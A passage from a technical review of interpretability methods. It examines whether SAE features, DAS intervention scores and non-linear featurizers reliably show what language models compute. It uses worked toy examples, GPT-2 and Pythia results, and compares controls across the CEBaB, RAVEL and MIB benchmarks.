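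The addition example is relevant to MIB, where no method could isolate the carried digit. A low DAS score shows something is wrong with the hypothesis or the search, but it doesn't suggest a better hypothesis. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found suggest that the model combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit. They studied a different model, so someone would still have to test this hypothesis on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

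The strongest evidence against this defence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who made two discoveries with SAEs and then repeated both without them. One SAE feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. A vote among three language models marked 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences as wrong. Logistic regression on the activations also revealed this kind of error, although the SAE feature did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

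The other discovery was a flaw in a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. An SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation did well on this task because the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It also responded most strongly to punctuation, so a researcher could have found the flaw without an SAE.

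These results don't contradict the headline experiment, because its baselines, as Peng and colleagues list them, don't include training a classifier and then reading its strongest examples. That comparison would be a harder test for the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs have an advantage in principle, because a classifier gives one overall direction, while an SAE can split the evidence into several features that a person can examine separately. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say it is reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs, but that this is different from believing the current ones are great.

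Checking each hypothesis afterwards can catch a wrong description but not a missing concept. In the probing study, for example, a feature that detected places in Italy had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who labelled the texts for that description would soon notice that it was wrong. But if the SAE has absorbed a concept into other features or left it in the reconstruction error, the concept may never appear on the list of candidates to check.

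## Whether a high intervention score shows what the model computes

When swapping activations along a direction changes a model's answer as a hypothesis predicts, researchers usually conclude that the model stores the concept along that direction. DAS leads in RAVEL and MIB because of such swaps. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because a swap can change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the featurizer is unrestricted.

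### A direction that combines two useless ones

Makelov and colleagues begin with a network small enough to check by hand. From an input *x*, it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then the output

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

which equals *x*. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also varies with the input, but it is disconnected from the output because its weight is zero. The second is dormant: changing it would change the output, but it is zero for every input.

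Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the first and second units. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

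| What the researcher swaps | New hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both of these units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixed direction does as well on the test as the third unit. Its disconnected part supplies the difference between the two inputs, and its dormant part turns that difference into a change in the output. Swapping both units completely does not change the output, because the second unit then takes the source's value, which is zero.

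### The same effect in GPT-2

An MLP in a transformer has many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 internal values, and a matrix then maps them to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the internal activation therefore have no effect on anything that follows.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in indirect object identification. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and the name movers in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier research had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for the name's position inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped each direction between prompts that differ only in the order of the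 names, so a successful swap makes the model choose the wrong name. Their main measure is

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the swap / logit difference before it)

A decrease of 100% means that the model gives both names the same probability, and a larger decrease means that it gives the wrong name a higher probability. Each cell in the table gives the average decrease and then the share of answers that changed to the wrong name, both in percent.

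| What the researchers swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 / 0.0 | 124 / 54.8 |
| Direction learned by DAS | 47 / 4.2 | 141 / 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 14 / 0.2 | 128 / 63.1 |
| Disconnected part alone | 0 / 0.0 | 14 / 0.4 |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Swapping the whole MLP activation even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The equivalent changes in the residual stream made little difference. The comparison is not exact, because every direction in the residual stream reaches some later component, so "disconnected" there means only that the direction does not directly affect where the three main name movers attend.

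Overfitting can't explain the MLP result, since the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such an effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect these directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The MLP's internal values vary with the feature because the MLP reads the residual stream, and some combination of those values will write to the direction that the later component reads.

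They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain the earlier finding that small changes to an MLP's weights can alter a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it.

### The reply from the inventors of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Five of them had introduced DAS the year before. Their simplest objection is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own run, DAS scored 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher using interchange intervention accuracy would have correctly chosen the residual stream. The logit measure can exaggerate a weak effect. If the probability of the right name falls from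 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a decrease of about 50%, although the answer stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with this effect would together reverse the answer. The choice of measure matters for MIB because it scores indirect object identification by logit differences, so a direction with a partial effect could improve a method's score even if it never changed an answer.

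Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiment on facts, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to match an algorithm that always returns the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Their third objection concerns the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. In the toy network, removing it from the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the unit that carries the signal looks illusory too. But this calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, whereas the code from Makelov and colleagues rescales it to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the mixed direction. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two in the toy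 network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a route that the model uses. If a researcher describes the first two hidden units by their coordinates along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, the toy network computes

y = x − x + x

In this description, the mixed direction always contributes *x* to the output, and the direction at right angles to it always cancels that contribution. The swap changes only the value along the mixed direction. Wu and colleagues consider this description as true as the original one, so they call the mixed direction a discovery about distributed representations.

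Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. In a transformer, however, the same change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's internal values with the residual stream, and different components seem to have different functions. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains signals that cancel almost exactly. Their experiment with random weights supports their position, since an MLP that has learned nothing can hardly have a mechanism for the task.

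The two groups agree more about the practical lesson than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream, where the direction they found passed their checks, and Geiger became a co-author of the 2024 version of their paper. RAVEL's original experiments also use DAS in the residual stream.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS allows only rotations, but causal abstraction does not require the featurizer to be linear. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without that restriction. They allow any one-to-one map between activations and features, provided that it treats each layer separately. They then prove that a perfect match between network and algorithm exists under five assumptions:

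- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, and prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights.

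The proof constructs a map that does the algorithm's work itself:

1. Encode every activation that arises from an input so that each coordinate, on its own, identifies the input. This is possible because a single real number can distinguish countably many cases.
2. Assign a coordinate to each causal variable. Since the coordinate identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.
3. After a swap, different coordinates identify different inputs, a combination that no ordinary activation has. The map can therefore decode it to any unused activation, so choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

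The third step never runs out of activations, because the network's output changes continuously and so infinitely many activations lead to each answer.

For example, an intervention might replace the carried digit in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, so the algorithm predicts 32. After the swap, one coordinate identifies 30 + 47 and the rest identify 17 + 25. Together they determine the prediction, and the map can decode them to an activation from which the model answers "32", giving a perfect score even if the model doesn't compute a carry.

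The theorem proves only that such a map exists. The map needs unlimited numerical precision and a separate decision for each combination of inputs. Nothing guarantees that training could find it or that a learned version would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

### High scores on untrained networks

Their experiments show that trainable maps can come close to this result. Sutter and colleagues compared individual neurons, rotations like those of DAS, and reversible residual networks, which are non-linear but have an exact inverse. The first task came from the original DAS experiments, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects are alike. Accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. On networks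 with random weights, the most powerful maps still scored over 80%, where guessing should give about 50%.

They also tried indirect object identification on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached almost perfect accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% before, at and after that point. A rotation approached this score only on the fully trained model.

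The training and test sentences differed, but they shared names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with names absent from the training sentences, even the complex maps failed on the untrained version. On the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to represent their order.

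Even a powerful map can't learn everything the theorem allows. In the task with pairs of objects, one hypothesis was that the network copies the first object and uses it later. Accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit this hypothesis almost perfectly on 1,000 examples, but with 1.28 million examples its accuracy was no more than 55%, even on its training data.

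### Why linear maps help, and what justifies them

A rotation blocks the third step of the proof. The directions DAS learns determine the new activation for every pair of base and source, so the map can't decode each combination to a convenient answer. This protection is weaker with few training pairs.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested whether linear maps can identify the algorithm that a network uses. They chose two formulas that always give the same answer:

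(a and b) or (b and c)

b and (a or c)

They trained one network to store the two bracketed parts of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store *b* and (*a* or *c*). They then tested each network for both algorithms. The table gives approximate accuracies in percent for the second layer.

| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
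| First formula | First formula | 100 | 100 |
| First formula | Second formula | 75 | Nearly 100 |
| Second formula | Second formula | 100 | 100 |
| Second formula | First formula | 65 | 100 |

The right algorithm scored higher in both networks with rotations, while the algorithms scored almost the same with non-linear maps. This is good evidence for rotations, but training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, where they are easy to find with a rotation. A network trained in the ordinary way might store them differently.

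If a model stores a concept non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, leading the researcher to wrongly conclude that it is absent. This may explain MIB's missing carry. Allowing non-linear maps would remove that risk but make success less informative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. They are inclined to trust linear maps because their scores rise as the model learns the task, but they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so the maps may have partly learned the task themselves.

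*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends linear maps on empirical grounds, pointing out that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly. The known exceptions were smaller or more specialized networks, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but DAS may still work in such cases. A circle lies in a plane, so DAS can swap a day of the week by swapping the two dimensions of that plane. Still, the lack of known non-linear examples is only weak evidence that none exist, because most researchers have searched with linear methods.

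Linear maps can also mislead, as the subspace illusion shows. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that imitate a causal variable by linking features that have no causal connection in the model. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The maps that made such links could stretch and mix coordinates as well as rotate them. Pure rotations were safer but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. The paper recommends trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking for parasitic links.

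*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect score, where a network and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, may not reveal where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own separate block of the network. But separate blocks alone would not prevent Sutter's result, because his map gives each variable its own coordinate. Preventing it also requires some limit on how the map creates the blocks.

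### Activations outside the normal range

The subspace illusion and the theorem both depend on activations that no input produces. In the toy network, every normal activation has the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so (3, 2, 1) can arise only from an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many common intervention methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. In synthetic examples, this can activate a hidden pathway that produces the behavior the hypothesis predicts. It can also cause dormant changes, which a test may miss because they affect the model's behavior only in other situations.

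An intervention can leave the normal range and still be valid. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes harmless departures, in directions that later computation ignores, from pernicious ones that activate a hidden pathway. Distance from normal activations can be a misleading warning sign. In the toy network, the swap that uses the real route departs further from normal than the swap along the misleading direction. Swapping the third unit, which uses the real route, gives (1, 0, 5), about 2.8 from the nearest normal activation, (3, 0, 3). Swapping the misleading direction gives (3, 2, 1), about 2.4 from (2, 0, 2).

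In a real model, checking any such warning sign is hard because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. One alternative is to discourage divergent representations while learning the features. The study of divergent representations did this by modifying the training loss, focusing on the subspaces that affect the output, and got better results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. It is unknown whether this would change how methods rank on RAVEL or MIB.

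RAVEL and MIB both depend on swapped activations. CEBaB avoids this problem in its reference measurements by running the classifier normally on the original and edited reviews.

### Controls in the three benchmarks

Four kinds of control would make a high score more informative. None of the benchmarks includes them all.

| Control | CEBaB | RAVEL | MIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test cases | Reviews from unseen families | Unseen entities or unseen contexts | Private test data, with unseen names and objects for indirect object identification |
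| Untrained or partly random network | No | No | No |
| Network with a known mechanism | No | No | In the circuit track only |
| Limit on the featurizer's capacity | Not applicable | No | No |

Testing on new cases shows whether a map has memorized its training data. RAVEL's unseen entities test this more strictly than its unseen contexts. The non-linear maps for untrained Pythia models failed this kind of test. But the MLP direction in GPT-2 passed, because a misleading route can work for every name. RAVEL's Isolation score helps by penalizing side effects, but a misleading route could be as selective as a real one.

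Tests on random networks address that weakness. If a method succeeds equally well after a researcher randomizes the component under study, its success is not evidence about what that component learned. An untrained model is no use for RAVEL because it has learned no facts about cities, but researchers could randomize one component and leave the rest intact, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP. They could also train the featurizer on arbitrary labels to measure how much it can memorize. Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark for linguistic tasks, applied this kind of control to causal methods. The SAEs with random parts are a similar control, but they test whether the dictionary, rather than the language model, needs training.

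The most direct check is to test a method on a model whose mechanism is already known. MIB includes one such model, from InterpBench, but uses it only to score circuits. The two networks with built-in formulas could provide an equivalent test for causal variables, since a good method should find the variables in one network and fail to find them in the other. In real language models, partial knowledge of the mechanism can help. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in GPT-2's residual stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The direction that DAS had learned from the model's answers had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This agreement is much stronger evidence than the intervention score alone, but it required an earlier, detailed analysis of the circuit.

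Limits on capacity matter most for non-linear featurizers, such as those that raised MIB's scores for cities. Arad and colleagues had asked for more controls for these featurizers. Any single limit would be arbitrary, so researchers could report accuracy for maps of several sizes. As the largest Pythia model was trained, maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect accuracy, whereas the untrained model required a larger map. This difference is evidence of something the model learned, and researchers would have missed it if they had tested only an eight-layer map. MIB ranks featurizers by accuracy without adjusting for their size, so a method can move up the leaderboard by doing more of the computation itself.
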